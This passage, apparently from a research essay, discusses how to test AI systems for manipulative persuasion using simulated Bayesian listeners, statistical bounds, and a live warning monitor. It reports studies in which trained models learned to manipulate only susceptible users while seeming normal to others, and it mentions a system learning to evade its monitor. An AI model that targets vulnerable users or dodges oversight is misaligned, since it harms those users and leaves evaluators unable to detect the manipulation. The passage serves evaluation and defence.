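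Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener around a small network of related beliefs. For example, the belief that social media makes people stupid might depend on whether short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs they affect and how strongly. The network then updates its probabilities, and the language model writes a reply to match. Another language model scored these listeners 81 out of 100 for resembling humans, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary language model playing a listener. The choice of simulator matters because a naive persuader moved the ordinary model 8 points towards its goal but moved the network 7 points away.

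A human-like simulator can stand in for the real person in the test, but it shouldn't supply the envelope, because it would include the public's biases. The network is still useful because its beliefs are explicit. The simulation gives each listener a susceptibility to logical, emotional or authoritative language, and an evaluator could remove the emotional one and set the others by a norm. The evaluator would still depend on a language model's estimate of each argument's strength, so the uncertainty of step 3 would remain in the simulator.

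A more direct approach is to give a language model the equation it should follow. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. They told models playing the court to update by Bayes' rule or by one of several distortions of it, including Grether's rule. Large models followed the general pattern of each rule. But all the models convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final answer.

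Training small models on the equations reduced their errors, but not enough to be useful in an envelope. For one model, the average gap between its belief and the equation's answer fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on rules with unfamiliar settings. The examples in earlier sections depended on gaps of 0.05 or less. Since a computer can solve Grether's equation exactly, it seems better to use a language model to estimate the likelihood ratios and ordinary arithmetic to do the updating.

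The test also needs a range of listeners, because de Clippel and Zhang's result implies that the listener who is hardest to exploit in one problem may not be the hardest in the next. However, when Cheng and colleagues trained persuaders against varied listeners, those persuaders changed beliefs 2.5–12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesians. A good set of simulated listeners, once published, could therefore also be used to train more effective persuaders.

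The Bounded Pragmatic Listener is the closest thing to a ready-made envelope. Madhyastha (2026) presents it as work in progress in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*. Its three settings are how many layers of a speaker's intentions the listener considers, how faithfully she keeps her prior, and how many remembered examples she compares a claim with. Nine versions range from a very limited listener to a "near-rational" one. If both of these listeners start with a prior of 0.10 and fully trust the source, the limited listener's prior rises to 0.43 before she considers the message, while the near-rational listener's rises only to 0.11.

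An evaluator could draw the envelope's boundary somewhere along this range, but two features of the model make this difficult. One is that more sophistication doesn't always protect a listener. If someone hints that "everyone in government knows" about a cover-up, a literal-minded listener may ignore the hint, while one who thinks about what other people believe may take it as a sign of consensus. The insinuation could then pass the test because it moves the more sophisticated listener.

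The model's treatment of distrust is a worse problem. When a source isn't credible, the listener's prior moves towards 50%. With a credibility of 0.2 out of 1, even the near-rational listener's prior for an absurd claim rises from 1% to 40%, when it should stay near 1%. If the envelope included her, almost no rumour from a disreputable website would count as manipulation. Madhyastha has tested the model mainly on how well it predicts fact-checkers' verdicts, which doesn't show whether its listeners update as people do.

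### Systems that pick out susceptible users

Even a good set of listeners can miss manipulation if the system behaves differently with different people. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with everyone else.

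Such a system would do well in most of the experiments described above. If it moved each susceptible user by 40 points and nobody else, the average shift would be 0.8 points. A trial with 100 random people would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users at all. Evaluators apply an envelope test to each conversation separately, so the harm to a few users isn't averaged with everyone else's results, but they can only test the conversations they collect. Those conversations need to include people, or simulated people, who show the signs of susceptibility that the system has learned to look for.

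Later studies give a mixed picture of how much targeting adds. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about their listeners increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The 2026 experiments found a significant advantage for AI over human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups of listeners, so the AI's success didn't depend on one kind of person. But those averages can't rule out a large effect on a small minority, and the split that Moore and colleagues found suggests that people differ greatly in how far they move. None of these studies repeats Williams and Carroll's set-up with real users, so they don't show how readily a commercial system would learn the same behaviour.

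### From tested conversations to a guarantee

If evaluators test 10,000 random conversations and find no manipulation, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that holds 100 million conversations a day could still manipulate users in about 30,000 of them. The bound holds only while the system's users and behaviour resemble those in the test.

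A proof would have to show, for every message the system might send and every user it might meet, that if the message moves the user, it also moves some member of the envelope. Checking messages one by one is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 messages of 100 fragments. The proof would instead need a general rule for how much evidence any message contains, and a limit on how the system can behave.

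It would also need a model of how users can react, since even small talk would wrongly move some conceivable listener.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a speaker who chooses which true facts to report to a Bayesian listener. Even when every probability is known, finding a selection that raises her belief above a given level is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a particular selection does so is quick, but 30 facts allow more than a billion selections.

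The difficulty comes from how facts interact. If a lamp is on when its two switches are in the same position, learning that one switch is up leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 50%, but learning that both are up makes it certain. A speaker therefore can't always build a persuasive case by collecting facts that are persuasive alone. Proving that no selection of facts could persuade the listener is harder still in one respect, because no known method always gives a short proof. The result describes the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking can be easy. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the speaker can report only the favourable ones.

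Checking one message for manipulation is easier than ruling it out in every possible message, which favours a monitor that examines each reply as the system writes it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried something similar with 488 people who sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden objective. Their interface pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. People who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the agent's objective than people who didn't.

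The warnings revealed both the agent's goal and its tactics, so the result mixes two effects. Even a perfectly rational listener should trust advice less after learning that the adviser has a hidden motive. A third group that learned only about the motive would help separate the two effects. Any further drop among people who also saw the tactics would suggest that faulty reasoning had played a part, unless the labels made them too suspicious.

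A monitor based on an envelope would estimate each reply's likelihood ratio, add up the effects over the conversation, and warn the user when her beliefs had shifted further than those of any listener in the envelope would. It would need regular reports of her beliefs or a good way to infer them. Developers would also have to keep the monitor's results out of the system's training, so that the system doesn't learn to evade the monitor.
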